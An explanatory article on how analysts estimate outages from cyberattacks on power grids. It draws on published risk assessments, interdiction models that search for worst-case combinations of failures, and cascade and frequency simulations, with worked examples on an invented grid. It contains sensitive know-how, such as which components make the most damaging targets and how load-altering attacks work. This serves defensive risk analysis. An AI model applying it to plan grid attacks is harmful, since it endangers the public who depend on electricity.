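# How large an outage could a cyberattack on the power grid cause? Making and judging the estimates

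## What an outage estimate has to answer

A cyberattack on a power grid interferes with the computers that monitor and control the electricity supply, in order to cut off customers or damage equipment. In a small-scale example from 2015, an attack on distribution companies in Ukraine cut off more than 225,000 customers for several hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Cybersecurity* (2018). Published estimates of how much worse an attack could be vary widely. The US Intelligence Community judged in its 2019 threat assessment that Russia could disrupt an American distribution network "for at least a few hours". The British government's 2023 risk register, as reported by the trade outlet Professional Security, described a cyberattack that blacks out all of Great Britain, with power taking up to seven days to restore. In Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), a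 scenario from the London insurance market, 93 million Americans lose power, some of them for weeks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the National Research Council concluded in 2012 that well-informed terrorists could black out a large region for "weeks or even months". The 18-month figure in *Shockingly vulnerable US power grid could result in 18-month nationwide blackout* (Nesi, 2026), a New York Post story drawing on the New York Times Magazine, is for gunfire at substations, not hacking.

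The estimates range from a few hours to 18 months, so the longest is thousands of times the shortest. Much of that gap exists because authors are answering different questions, and telling those questions apart takes some knowledge of how a grid works.

### How a grid holds together

Power plants generate electricity, often far from the cities that use it. Transformers at the plant raise the voltage, and transmission lines carry the power long distances, at 115,000 to 765,000 volts in the United States. High voltage saves energy because the power on a line is voltage times current, while the heat lost in the wire grows with the square of the current. Ten times the voltage therefore moves the same power with a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Nearer the customers, substations lower the voltage and distribution lines carry the power to the meter. Substations, where lines meet,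 hold large transformers, circuit breakers and the switches that connect lines to one another. Much smaller transformers near the customers, often on utility poles, make the last cut in voltage. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) counted more than 7,300 power plants, nearly 160,000 miles of high-voltage line and 145 million customers. *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, put the number of substations at about 15,000.

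Most distribution networks branch like a tree, so a broken line cuts off only the customers beyond it. Transmission lines form a mesh, so if one line goes out, power takes other routes and customers usually notice nothing. But failures can also spread through the mesh. Most outages start in distribution and stay there. Outages that start in transmission are rarer, but the National Academies found that they can black out customers hundreds of miles away within seconds or a few minutes.

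Power lines store no electricity, so plants must produce what customers use at the moment they use it. The generators on a grid all turn in step, and in North America their rotation produces an alternating current of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down, and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. Straying outside a narrow band around 60 Hz can damage equipment, so several layers of control work to keep the frequency within it. The inertia of the rotors limits how fast the frequency can fall. Governors, which are automatic controls on individual generators, raise output as it drops. A wider control scheme also adjusts the plants every few seconds. If these measures fall short, automatic load shedding cuts off blocks of customers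 so that the rest keep their supply.

Protective relays guard grid equipment from damage. When a relay detects a fault on a line or transformer, it opens the surrounding circuit breakers within tens or hundreds of milliseconds, before a person could react. The power that the equipment was carrying then shifts to neighbouring lines and transformers, which may overload and disconnect in turn. A chain of such losses is called a cascade. Operators in control centres monitor the grid through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which gathers measurements from substations and sends commands back. Software re-estimates the state of the whole network about every 30 seconds.

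The size of an outage depends heavily on how much equipment the relays protect from damage. Operators can switch equipment back on if an attack only turned it off, but wrecked equipment requires spare parts. Substations and their transformers have no standard design, and the National Academies note that replacing custom-built ones can take months or even years.

### Three grids, not one

The contiguous United States has three main power grids, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections, rather than a single national one. The Eastern and Western grids extend into Canada. All generators within an interconnection run in step with each other. Only a few direct-current links connect the three grids, and these carry a modest amount of power without tying the grids' frequencies together. A frequency collapse in the East therefore has no direct electrical path into Texas or the West.

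A nationwide blackout would require all three interconnections to collapse, so anyone who predicts one needs to explain why they would fail together. Either attackers succeed against each grid separately, or a flaw, supplier or control product that the grids share makes all three fail at once (a common-mode failure). Divided control is another obstacle. The Energy Information Administration listed 74 balancing authorities, the bodies that match supply to demand hour by hour, across the three interconnections. The Congressional Research Service also mentions the argument that a nationwide cyber event is less likely because American utilities have modernised unevenly. That argument is weaker where utilities buy the same equipment.

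Great Britain, by contrast, has one transmission system, so its total failure is by definition nationwide. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* entry in the risk register. The British figure of seven days and the American figure of 18 months are both described as "nationwide", but they refer to very different physical events.

### Region R

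Region R is an invented grid that makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It is an island system that runs at 60 Hz and has no links to any neighbour. All its figures are made up and simplified. For example, its demand stays the same day and night, unlike any real grid's.

| Property of Region R | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 25 million | each person accounts for 2 kilowatts of demand |
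| Demand | 50 GW, constant | 1,200 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day |
| Available generation | 60 GW | 10 GW more than demand |
| Fast reserve | 3 GW | the part of the spare 10 GW that can respond within seconds |
| Automatic load shedding | up to 12.5 GW | a quarter of all demand |
| Energy in rotating machines | 240 GW-seconds | equal to 4.8 seconds of demand |

The last row sets the pace of everything else. A rotor's energy grows with the square of its speed, from which it follows that the frequency starts to fall at a rate of

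60 Hz × (power lost) ÷ (2 × stored energy).

If plants producing 3 GW suddenly stop, the grid's frequency starts to fall at 60 × 3 ÷ 480, or 0.375 Hz per second, ignoring the inertia lost with the plants. The fast reserve can just cover this loss if it arrives within seconds. On paper, the reserve and load shedding together can make up for a sudden loss of 15.5 GW, but it takes a simulation to determine whether they would do so in time as power shifts from line to line.

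### People, duration and energy

Headlines run three measures together: how many people lose power, for how long, and how much electricity goes undelivered.

The number of people affected by an outage is easy to get wrong because utilities count customers, and each customer is a meter. With 145 million meters for some 320 million Americans, one customer stands for about 2.2 people. Even careful sources mix the two up. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) lists the 1977 New York City blackout as an interruption to 9 million "customers". That is more than the 8.5 million people who lived in the city in 2015, so the figure must be a count of people.

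A count of affected customers also leaves out how long the outage lasted. In the same list, a 1981 failure in Idaho, Utah and Wyoming and a 1982 failure in Oregon each hit about a million customers, but one lasted seven hours and the other an hour and a half. Megawatts leave out duration too, because they measure the rate of supply rather than the amount. The 1977 blackout interrupted 6,000 megawatts, and the longest anyone waited for power was 24 hours, so customers went without at most 144 GWh and probably much less.

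Unserved energy, the electricity that customers would have used had the outage not happened, combines extent and duration. So does a simpler measure, outage-days: plot the share of customers without power against time in days, and take the area under the curve. In Region R one outage-day is always 1,200 GWh. Three quite different events can then come out equal:

| Event in Region R | People cut off | Duration | Outage-days | Unserved energy |
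|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout of the whole region | 25 million | 12 hours | 0.5 | 600 GWh |
| Loss of a tenth of the region | 2.5 million | 5 days | 0.5 | 600 GWh |
| Loss of a hundredth of the region | 250,000 | 50 days | 0.5 | 600 GWh |

They would not do equal harm, because most households can sit out half a day without power, while fifty days can empty a town. But the table shows how an accurate headline can mislead. Suppose all of Region R goes dark, 99 percent of customers get power back after 12 hours, and the last 1 percent wait 50 days. "Blackout hits 25 million, lasts up to 50 days" would be true, but a reader who assumed the whole region was out for 50 days would calculate 60,000 GWh of unserved energy, fifty times the actual figure of about 1,200 GWh.

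Shortages also inflate the headcount. When supply falls short but the grid is still running, operators can cut off groups of customers in turn, typically for 20 to 30 minutes each. If Region R were 5 GW short, half-hour turns would reach all 25 million people within five hours and leave 25 GWh of demand unmet. A blackout here means the loss of supply to all or nearly all customers in an area, so these rotating cuts do not qualify. They are even further from what the National Academies call a large-area, long-duration outage, which stretches over several utilities' territories or states and lasts several days or longer.

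### Five questions in order

Anyone estimating the worst attack has to state or assume what fails first, how far the failure spreads, what equipment it destroys, how fast power returns, and what the outage costs.

What fails first depends on how many components the attackers can reach, at which level of the grid, and whether they can act on all of them at once. Region R is prepared for the loss of 2 GW but not 20 GW. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) says that AI can automate the launching of cyberattacks, making them faster and lowering the barrier to entry. Those changes affect this step of the estimate before any other.

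An outage does not spread in proportion to the initial failure. The National Academies plotted 1,002 American outages from 1984 to 2015 and found that a curve fitted to those below 500 megawatts badly underpredicts the large ones. Small outages are a poor guide to large ones, so an estimate needs a model of the cascade or a good reason for doing without one.

Destruction of equipment and loss of supply are separate matters, though accounts of grid attacks often treat them as one. In 2013 gunmen knocked out 17 large transformers at a Californian substation. Operators avoided a blackout by rerouting power around the site, which the utility took 27 days to repair. A cascading failure, by contrast, can black out several states and leave most of the equipment intact. Hacking and physical attack differ mainly in how much equipment they destroy. The National Research Council, as quoted by the Congressional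 Research Service, judged that cyberattacks alone "are unlikely to cause extended outages", though they could magnify the damage from a physical attack. Anyone who estimates that a cyberattack would cause an outage lasting months has to show how it would break equipment that takes months to replace.

The speed of recovery depends on how long operators need to restart the undamaged parts of the grid and how long it takes to repair or replace the damaged parts. Operators can restore partial service, with outages rotated among customers, long before the last replacement transformer arrives. An estimate that uses a transformer's delivery time as the length of the blackout leaves out this partial recovery.

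Cost comes last because it is calculated from all the other answers and a value for each kilowatt-hour not supplied, which changes as an outage continues. Errors in these inputs multiply. An estimate that doubles the true number of people affected and triples the true duration will overstate unserved energy by a factor of six, before any error in the value per kilowatt-hour.

### Prediction, stress test and worst case

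A prediction states how likely an outage of a given size is within a given time. Of the estimates above, the British ones come closest to this, because the register gives each scenario a likelihood, over two years for malicious acts and five years for other risks. The 2026 guide rates a national power outage from any cause as low in likelihood and catastrophic in impact.

A stress test assumes an event in order to examine how an organisation would cope with it. Lloyd's describes *Business Blackout*, a report written at Cambridge, as a "hypothetical stress test scenario" and "not a prediction". *Business Blackout* judges its event to fall within the one-in-200 benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. But it selects the event to show the complexity of insurance cover, and tries to avoid one in which the US government would step in to pay. Those reasons make sense for an insurer but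 have little to do with how large an outage could get. The distinction between a stress test and a prediction is easily lost when others cite the scenario, as when the Congressional Research Service listed it three years later among "similar conclusions" about what an attack could do.

A worst case is the upper end of what could happen, so it is meaningful only with a stated limit on what counts as possible. The UK government uses a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The American intelligence assessment of "at least a few hours" is a minimum for what Russia could do, so it does not contradict a British maximum of seven days, or even a much higher one. If there is no limit on what the attackers can do, every component fails and the worst case is that everyone loses power indefinitely. To make a useful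 estimate, an analyst must first set a limit on how many components the attackers can disable, and then look for the combination that does the most harm.

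## Finding the worst combination of failures

Analysts choose the initial failures in a simulated attack by drawing them at random, scripting them in advance, or having a computer search for the most harmful set.

Random draws give an average and a spread of outcomes. That suits storms and worn-out equipment, where nobody picks what fails. It is a poor way to study attackers, who may choose the most harmful combinations, because those are rare and random draws can easily miss them. If only one of a million possible pairs of components would black out a region, 10,000 random draws have about a 1 percent chance of including it.

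A scripted scenario, such as the one in Lloyd's *Business Blackout*, can show how much harm a particular set of failures would do, provided the model of the grid is right. Anyone able to cause those failures could then do at least that much harm. But another set of the same size could do more, and the scripted failures may not be feasible.

A worst-case search can find a set of failures and prove that no other set within a stated limit does more harm in the model. It is the only one of these methods that gives an upper bound on the harm, though the bound applies to the model and not to the real grid. Engineers call the loss of k components out of N an N-k event, and they call models that search for the worst such event interdiction models.

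### A town with two lines

Suppose a town uses 100 MW. A local plant can supply 40 MW, and two lines can each bring in 50 MW.

| What fails | Supply left | Demand cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140 MW | 0 |
| The plant | 100 MW | 0 |
| One line | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| The plant and one line | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| Both lines | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| Everything | 0 | 100 MW |

Losing either line alone cuts off 10 MW of the town's demand, so adding the two losses gives 20 MW, a third of the true figure for losing both. Ranking components one at a time would also put the plant last, because losing it alone cuts off nobody, yet losing it after a line has failed cuts off another 40 MW. Both errors arise because the town can draw on 40 MW more than it needs. The first 40 MW of lost supply therefore cuts off nobody, and each further megawatt lost cuts off a megawatt of demand.

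### The attacker's choice and the operator's reply

An interdiction model nests one optimisation inside another, hence the name "bilevel". In the outer problem, an attacker with a limited budget disables components. In the inner problem, the operator resets the power plants and cuts off as little demand as possible. The attacker moves first and foresees the reply:

max over attacks x of [ min over operator replies of Σ sᵢ ]

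Here sᵢ is the demand cut off at bus i, a bus being any point where lines, plants or customers connect. Sundar, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Credible Interdiction for Transmission Systems*, write out the rules for attacks on lines. With plants added, they are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Each component e is disabled or not | xₑ = 1 or 0 |
| The attack stays within budget B, at a cost of rₑ per component | Σ rₑxₑ ≤ B |
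| Power balances at every bus (generation g, demand d) | gᵢ + inflow − outflow = dᵢ − sᵢ |
| A plant stays within its capacity G, or at zero if disabled | 0 ≤ gᵢ ≤ Gᵢ(1 − xᵢ) |
| The operator cannot cut off more than the demand | 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ dᵢ |
| The flow f on a line stays within its limit F, or at zero if disabled | −Fₑ(1 − xₑ) ≤ fₑ ≤ Fₑ(1 − xₑ) |
| Physics sets the flow on each working line from i to j | fₑ = bₑ(θᵢ − θⱼ) |

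The last rule is the "DC" power-flow approximation. The phase angle θ measures how far the alternating voltage at one bus runs ahead of the voltage at another, and b is a property of the line. An operator can choose how much each plant produces, but the angles determine how the power divides among the lines. *The N - k Problem in Power Grids* (Bienstock and Verma, 2008) explains that the flow on a real grid depends on the sine of the angle difference, which the approximation replaces with the angle difference itself. This overstates the flow by less than 0.2 percent at a difference of 0.1 radians, but by 19 percent at 1 radian. Large differences are a sign of a grid under strain, so the approximation is least accurate in the situations an attack creates. It also leaves out voltage levels and the reactive power that supports them.

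### Solving the model

A grid with 5,000 lines has about 20.8 billion possible trios of lines, far too many to check one by one.

One way round this merges the two nested problems. With the attack held fixed, the operator's problem is a linear programme, meaning that it minimises a sum under linear limits. Such a problem has a partner, called its dual, which maximises a different sum and arrives at the same value. In the town, the dual has a single variable λ between 0 and 1: the demand that one more megawatt of supply would save. It is 0 when the town has enough power and 1 when it runs short. If p, a and b are the attacker's yes-or-no variables for the plant and the two lines, the demand cut off is

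max over λ of λ × (40p + 50a + 50b − 40).

Both levels now maximise, so we can combine them into one maximisation over p, a, b and λ to find the worst attack. Products such as λ × a are not linear, but because a can only be 0 or 1, we can replace λ × a with a new variable w. The constraints w ≥ 0, w ≤ a, w ≤ λ and w ≥ λ + a − 1 make w equal to the product. The result is a mixed-integer linear programme, which standard software can solve to a proven optimum. *Exact and Heuristic Approaches for the Stochastic N-k Interdiction in Power Grids* (Sundar, Mastin and colleagues, 2024) takes the same steps for a whole grid.

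This method is hard to use on large grids. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick reported in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids* (2009) that solving the problem for a 48-bus grid took up to three minutes, and that for a realistic grid with a few thousand buses, the problem needed too much memory even to set up. They instead used decomposition, which alternates between solving the attacker's problem and the operator's.

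Suppose the town's plant produces 40 MW and each of its two lines carries 30 MW. The computer assumes that losing a component cuts supply by at most the power it was carrying. If an attacker can disable two components, the pairs with the highest possible loss are the plant and either line, at up to 70 MW. The computer picks one of these pairs, solves the operator's problem, and finds that the town loses only 50 MW. It records the result as a new limit, tries the plant with the other line, and gets 50 MW again. The two lines together now have the highest possible loss, 60 MW. Solving the operator's problem gives the same figure, so the search ends because no other pair can exceed it. With only three components, the search still has to check every pair. On the 2009 regional grid, a few hundred rounds replaced an astronomical number of checks.

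The assumption behind the shortcut can fail. Salmeron and colleagues describe two parallel lines that share power equally, although one can carry 100 MW and the other only 10 MW. With both in service, the pair can carry just 20 MW before the weaker line reaches its limit. Disconnecting the weaker line raises that to 100 MW. They ran thousands of rounds without finding a case where the assumption failed, which is good evidence but not a proof.

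### What the searches found

Most later work builds on the model in Salmeron, Wood and Baldick's *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat* (2004). In that model, the attack budget is a number of people. It takes one person to disable an overhead line, two for a transformer, and three for a bus or a whole substation. Generators and underground cables cannot be attacked. On a standard 24-bus test grid with 2,850 MW of demand, the most damaging plan found for six people cut six lines and left 48 percent of demand unserved. Another six-person plan, against one substation and three lines, left 44 percent unserved.

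When they counted repair time, at three days for a line and 32 days for a transformer or substation, the plan with the substation became more harmful than the one with the six lines. A new search found an even worse plan, which left 557,712 MWh unserved, or 8.2 outage-days for that grid. When they made the two substations in that plan invulnerable, the worst attack they found caused about half as large an outage, at 4.0 outage-days. The 2004 search used a rule of thumb, so it may have missed a worse attack.

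The 2009 study examined a real American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses, 500 generating units and a peak demand of nearly 70,000 MW. To account for repair time, the model solves the operator's problem again at each stage of repair and at three levels of daily demand, multiplies each shortfall by its duration, and adds up the results. In the model, lines return to service after two days and substations after 15 days. Salmeron and colleagues searched once for the attack that cut off the most power at peak and once for the one that left the most energy unserved. Both attacks below use the same budget of 15 units.

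| Goal of the attack | What it disables | Peak power cut off | Unserved energy | Outage-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most power | 6 lines, 3 buses, 1 substation | 8.4 GW | 232 GWh | 0.2 |
| Most energy | 5 substations | about 6.3 GW | 1,095 GWh | 0.9 |

The outage-days are based on the study's demand profile, which totals roughly 1,190 GWh a day. The worst attack on five substations in a grid that size therefore cuts off less energy than one day of total blackout. In the attack aimed at peak power, the shortage ended after 180 hours, although the substation stayed out of service for another 180 hours.

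Salmeron and colleagues call their repair times generally optimistic, and replacing large transformers can take far longer. Even if every repair took ten times as long, the unserved energy would grow only tenfold. Five substations would be out for 150 days, but the region would lose only about nine outage-days.

### How harm grows with the number of failures

Bienstock and Verma choose a level of loss that nobody would tolerate and look for the fewest line failures that cause it. Fixing the number of failures instead can miss a much larger loss that takes only one more failure. In their hypothetical case, losing any two lines cuts supply by at most 5 percent, but losing a certain three cuts it by half. They concentrate on sets of two to five lines, since a computer can check single losses one at a time, and larger damaging sets are easier to find because there are many of them.

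More failures do not always cause more harm. Bienstock and Verma construct a small grid in which the operator cannot serve enough demand after losing one particular line, but can after losing any two. The grid's power plants cannot run below a minimum output, and the second failure reroutes their power in a way the remaining lines can handle.

In larger tests the growth looks more like the town's. Sundar, Mastin and colleagues studied a 73-bus test grid in 200 random cases, each with four to six components already out of service. The worst single additional loss cut off 152 MW on average, and the worst pair cut off 481 MW. Each of the next five components added about 355 MW. One would expect this pattern in a grid that has used up its spare capacity.

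Those searches let the attacker strike anywhere. In their work on credible interdiction, Sundar, Misra and colleagues confined the attack to lines within 500 km of one another on a 240-bus test grid. For six lines, that cut the worst case by 51 percent, while requiring the lines to connect to each other cut it by 40 percent. For two lines, the distance limit cut it by only 12 percent. Geographic limits make sense for saboteurs with vehicles or for a hurricane, but much less for someone working through a computer network, so the higher, unrestricted figures may suit a cyberattack better.

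Defender-attacker-defender models add a step before the attack, in which a defender with a separate budget decides what to protect. This turns the formula into a min-max-min. The models automate a choice that was made by hand in the 2004 test with two invulnerable substations. They are hard to solve and must be solved again from scratch whenever demand or either budget changes, according to *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025).

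### Better physics on smaller grids

In *Vulnerability Analysis Evaluating Bilevel Optimal Power Flow Approaches for Multiple Load Cases*, Tönges, Braun and Härtel (2025) compared the DC approximation with a fuller model that includes voltages and reactive power, using an 82-bus test grid. They took the five worst two-component attacks at each of 16 moments. The DC version missed 15.6 percent of these attacks, even when it could list 50 or more candidates for each moment, and it understated the lost load by about 4 percent on average. The worst attack also changed with the hour and the season. One attack's average loss was more than 77 percent of the highest average, but a search for only the worst attack at each moment would often have missed it.

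The fuller physics makes the search much slower. In *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) speed it up by training a neural network to predict how much demand the operator would have to cut off after a given set of failures. On grids of 14 and 118 buses, their method came within 5.8 percent of conventional methods on average and took less than a minute. But it excludes failures that split the grid into separate pieces. In the town, that would rule out the loss of both lines, which is the worst pair. The test grids were also far smaller than the 5,000-bus grid in the 2009 study, so an analyst still has to choose between the fuller physics and a full-sized grid.

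### Which way the assumptions push

Two standard assumptions push the estimate up. One is that the attacker knows everything, including the state of every line and how the operator will respond. This assumption matters mostly for small attacks. In a test grid studied by Sundar, Mastin and colleagues, an attacker who planned for the average state of the grid and ignored the particular outages did only a fifth of the possible harm when attacking one component. With ten components, the difference shrank to 1 percent.

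The other assumption is that every strike succeeds. If each attempt on the town's lines had an independent 80 percent chance of success, the expected loss would be about 42 MW instead of 60. The chance that six such attempts would all succeed is 26 percent. Sundar, Coffrin and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems*, relax this assumption by weighting the lost load by the probability that all k components fail together.

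These models assume an ideal operator, which lowers the estimated size of the outage. The operator sees the damage at once, finds the best possible response, and can smoothly adjust any plant's output or any customer's supply. Real operators work with incomplete information, and real plants have minimum outputs.

Leaving out cascades also lowers the estimate, sometimes by a lot. Suppose attackers suddenly switch off 20 GW of power plants in Region R. That leaves 40 GW of supply for 50 GW of demand, so an interdiction model without line limits would give an outage of 10 GW, a fifth of the region's demand. But fast reserve and automatic load shedding can make up for at most 15.5 GW of the lost generation. The frequency would start to fall at 2.5 Hz per second, and all 50 GW of demand could lose power.

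Some of these errors make the estimated outage too large and others make it too small, so the "worst case" from an interdiction model could be above or below the largest outage a real attack could cause. It is more reliable for comparing attacks and defences on the same grid than for predicting the size of an outage.

### Why the physical model does not fit a cyberattack

The 2004 study covered only physical attacks and assumed that the grid's control systems were secure. Its model can't be applied unchanged to cyberattacks, because the resources an attack requires, the repair times and the operator's response are all different.

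A saboteur has to disable each component separately, but a hacker who gets into a control network may gain control of everything it operates. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (Arguello, Johnson and Gearhart, 2021) therefore applies the attacker's budget to networks instead of equipment. The networks form a tree, with the body that balances the grid at the top, control centres below it and substations at the bottom. Entering a network uses one unit of the budget, and the attacker has to go through the network above it, so an attacker already inside a control centre can add a substation beneath it with one more unit. If one network controlled both of the town's lines, a single intrusion would cut off 60 MW, whereas a saboteur who could disable only one line would cut off 10 MW.

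Arguello and colleagues used the same structure to study a defence in which an administrator divides the networks into smaller ones before the attack. The best division reduced the worst case by 31 percent on a 9-bus grid and by 56 percent on a 30-bus grid. These are tiny test systems, and the model does not include cascading failures, so the percentages do not apply to a national grid.

Repair time matters even more. Interdiction models usually assume that an attack wrecks what it hits, but a hacker may only switch it off. If the five substations in the 2009 study were only switched off and came back after 12 hours, the unserved energy would be at most about 76 GWh instead of 1,095 GWh. Salmeron and colleagues left out cascades because they reasoned that operators could recover from one within hours or days, much sooner than they could replace damaged transformers. That is reasonable for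 bombs, but in an attack that breaks nothing, the cascade and the restart may account for most of the outage.

A cyberattack can also interfere with the operator's response, because operators monitor and control the grid through the same kind of systems the attacker has entered. In the town, an operator who loses one line and cannot start the local plant has to cut off 50 MW instead of 10.

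## Simulating how far the failure spreads

An interdiction model assumes the operator has all the time needed to rebalance the grid, so it estimates that losing 20 GW of Region R's power plants would cut off only 10 GW of demand. A cascade model starts from the same failures but simulates how the relays, generators and remaining lines respond, first over seconds and then over minutes.

### The first seconds

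The formula for the initial fall in Region R's frequency works for any grid, with f₀ as the nominal frequency, P as the power lost and E as the energy in the rotors:

rate of fall = f₀ × P ÷ (2E)

The formula includes the 2 because a 1 percent fall in frequency releases about 2 percent of E. It holds only for the first moment, before anything responds, and E should count only the rotating energy that remains after the plants disconnect. If losing 10 GW of plants in Region R also removed a fifth of the rotating energy, the frequency would fall at 1.56 Hz per second instead of 1.25. The figures below don't account for this reduction in E.

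Region R has 3 GW of fast reserve, and load shedding has to cover the rest of the shortfall. A full simulation would test whether it can do so in time. A common shortcut is to assume a total blackout whenever the frequency changes faster than some limit. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (Titz, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) sets that limit at 1 Hz per second.

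| Sudden loss in Region R | Initial fall | Load shedding needed | People cut off if shedding works | People cut off under the 1 Hz rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GW | 0.50 Hz per second | 1 GW | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 7.9 GW | 0.99 Hz per second | 4.9 GW | 2.45 million | 2.45 million |
| 8.1 GW | 1.01 Hz per second | 5.1 GW | 2.55 million | 25 million |
| 10 GW | 1.25 Hz per second | 7 GW | 3.5 million | 25 million |

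Under the rule, an extra 0.2 GW makes the outage ten times larger. A real grid may have a similar threshold, but its position depends on timing. Suppose Region R's relays start cutting off customers at 59 Hz and need half a second to act, and its power plants disconnect at 57 Hz to protect themselves. A 10 GW loss takes the frequency to 59 Hz in 0.8 seconds. Half a second later, at about 58.4 Hz, the relays cut off 7 GW of demand at once. The grid is still 3 GW short, so the frequency keeps falling at about 0.4 Hz per second, and the reserve has a little under four seconds to arrive before the plants disconnect. If it arrives in time, the region avoids a total blackout, even though the frequency has fallen far enough for the rule to predict one. If it takes ten seconds, everyone loses power.

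After a 20 GW loss, the relays act at about 57.8 Hz. They disconnect 12.5 GW of demand, the most they can, but the grid is still 7.5 GW short, and the frequency falls below 57 Hz less than a second later. The shortcut and the longer calculation give the same result in this case.

The rate of frequency change that a grid can tolerate depends partly on its protection settings. In Britain the limit used to be 0.125 Hz per second for no more than half a second, according to *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025). A programme to change these settings is raising the limit to 0.5 Hz per second, and to 1 Hz per second in some places.

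### Two national grids in simulation

Maksud and Lakshminarayana simulated a sudden rise in demand, as if someone had switched on many internet-connected car chargers and heat pumps at once. They used the operator's published 36-zone model of the British transmission grid, with about 40 GW of demand. An extra 660 MW lowered the frequency to 49.8 Hz, 900 MW lowered it to 49.5 Hz, and 1,027 MW lowered it to 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins. The last 127 MW lowered the frequency by more than twice as much as the 240 MW before it, so a trend fitted to the smaller attacks would not have predicted load shedding at 1,027 MW.

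Fast-acting batteries raised the threshold considerably, and with 500 MW of them, it took 1,541 MW of extra demand to reach 48.8 Hz. When the same 1,541 MW arrived in three steps over five seconds, the frequency took 85 seconds to fall that far instead of 28. Maksud and Lakshminarayana conclude that built-in delays in smart devices would give the grid more time to respond. The location of the extra demand changed the initial rate of fall by a factor of four but hardly changed the lowest frequency.

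They present 1,027 MW as the point where cascading effects begin. In their simulations, though, the relays at that point cut off 5 percent of demand, about 2 GW, and the frequency recovers to 49.9 Hz. One customer in twenty loses power, but the outage does not become a national blackout.

In the Swedish study *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025) use a much cruder grid, a standard test system with nine buses and three generators, and scale the attacks to Sweden's size. They chose this system over a 37-bus alternative because it better reproduced how the Swedish frequency moved after a nuclear plant disconnected in 2011. They also compared it with two disturbances from 2023. For the largest, a loss equal to 12 percent of Swedish generation, the model's frequency fell to 49.17 Hz and the real one to 49.3 Hz. The real frequency started at 50.1 Hz, which explains part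 of the gap. The model settled in about 12 seconds, while the real grid took about 30.

From further runs, Myrén and colleagues fitted a straight line:

lowest frequency = 49.92 − 0.06 × (imbalance as a percentage of generation)

They conclude that the batteries, heat pumps and other flexible devices already in Sweden could be enough to disrupt the grid nationally. Their line can be used to estimate how badly. They put the capacity of those devices in 2025 at 1,747 MW, or about 10 percent of generation. Even if attackers controlled all of it, the frequency would fall only to about 49.3 Hz, well above the 48.8 Hz at which Sweden automatically disconnects customers. Reaching 48.8 Hz would take about 19 percent of generation, or 3,300 MW. The forecast capacity for 2030 is 8,000 MW against 25,800 MW of demand, which would lower the frequency to about 48.1 Hz if the line holds that far. Load shedding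 would then start, but large power stations stay connected down to 47.5 Hz.

The straight line may well not hold, because the British results bend sharply just before load shedding and the Swedish model leaves out transmission-line limits, relays and geography, any of which could produce a bend. The two thresholds, 2.6 percent of demand in Britain and 19 percent of generation in Sweden, are not directly comparable. Sweden shares a frequency with its Nordic neighbours, whose generators help to absorb the shock, while Britain has to absorb it alone.

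### How an overload spreads

Overloaded lines usually fail more slowly than the frequency does. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and it may take seconds or minutes to touch a tree or trip its relay. Most models of this process follow the same steps, which Titz and colleagues set out for the European grid:

1. Remove the lines that have failed.
2. Recompute the flow on every line that is left.
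3. Disconnect the lines whose flow exceeds their limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no line is overloaded or the grid has split.
5. If it has split, compare generation with demand in each separate island and decide which islands survive.

To illustrate these steps, this example splits Region R into a western and an eastern half, each with 25 GW of demand and half of the rotating energy. Plants in the west produce 31 GW and plants in the east 19 GW, so 6 GW flows east over five lines that share it equally. Lines A, B and C can each carry 1.8 GW, line D 2.2 GW and line E 2.5 GW. The grid can lose any one line without overloading the others, because the remaining four would carry 1.5 GW each. An attacker then switches off lines A and B.

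| Round | Lines in service | Flow on each line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | A, B, C, D, E | 1.2 GW | no overload |
| 1 | C, D, E | 2.0 GW | C exceeds its limit and disconnects |
| 2 | D, E | 3.0 GW | D and E exceed their limits and disconnect |
| 3 | none | none | the region splits in two |

The cascade could have stopped in the first round if, before line C disconnected, eastern plants had raised their output by 0.6 GW and western plants had cut theirs by the same amount. Each line would then have carried 1.8 GW. Titz and colleagues hold generation constant during a cascade, so their simulation excludes this adjustment. An analyst who gave the operator ten minutes between rounds to adjust generation would find no outage from the same two failures.

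Once the region has split, the east is 6 GW short and the west has 6 GW too much. The frequency falls at 1.5 Hz per second in the east and rises at the same rate in the west. What happens next depends on a rule that the analyst chooses, and published models use different rules. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) let generators adjust by up to 10 percent, shut some of them down if there is still too much supply, and then cut off just enough customers to restore the balance. In *Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems*, Nazari and Varmazyari (2026) keep the power on only in the island that contains a designated reference generator. Titz and colleagues apply the 1 Hz rule to each island.

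| Rule for the islands | Model | People cut off in Region R |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off just enough customers | Hines and colleagues | at most 3 million |
| Keep only the island with the reference generator (here the west) | Nazari and Varmazyari | 12.5 million |
| Black out any island that changes by more than 1 Hz per second | Titz and colleagues | 25 million |

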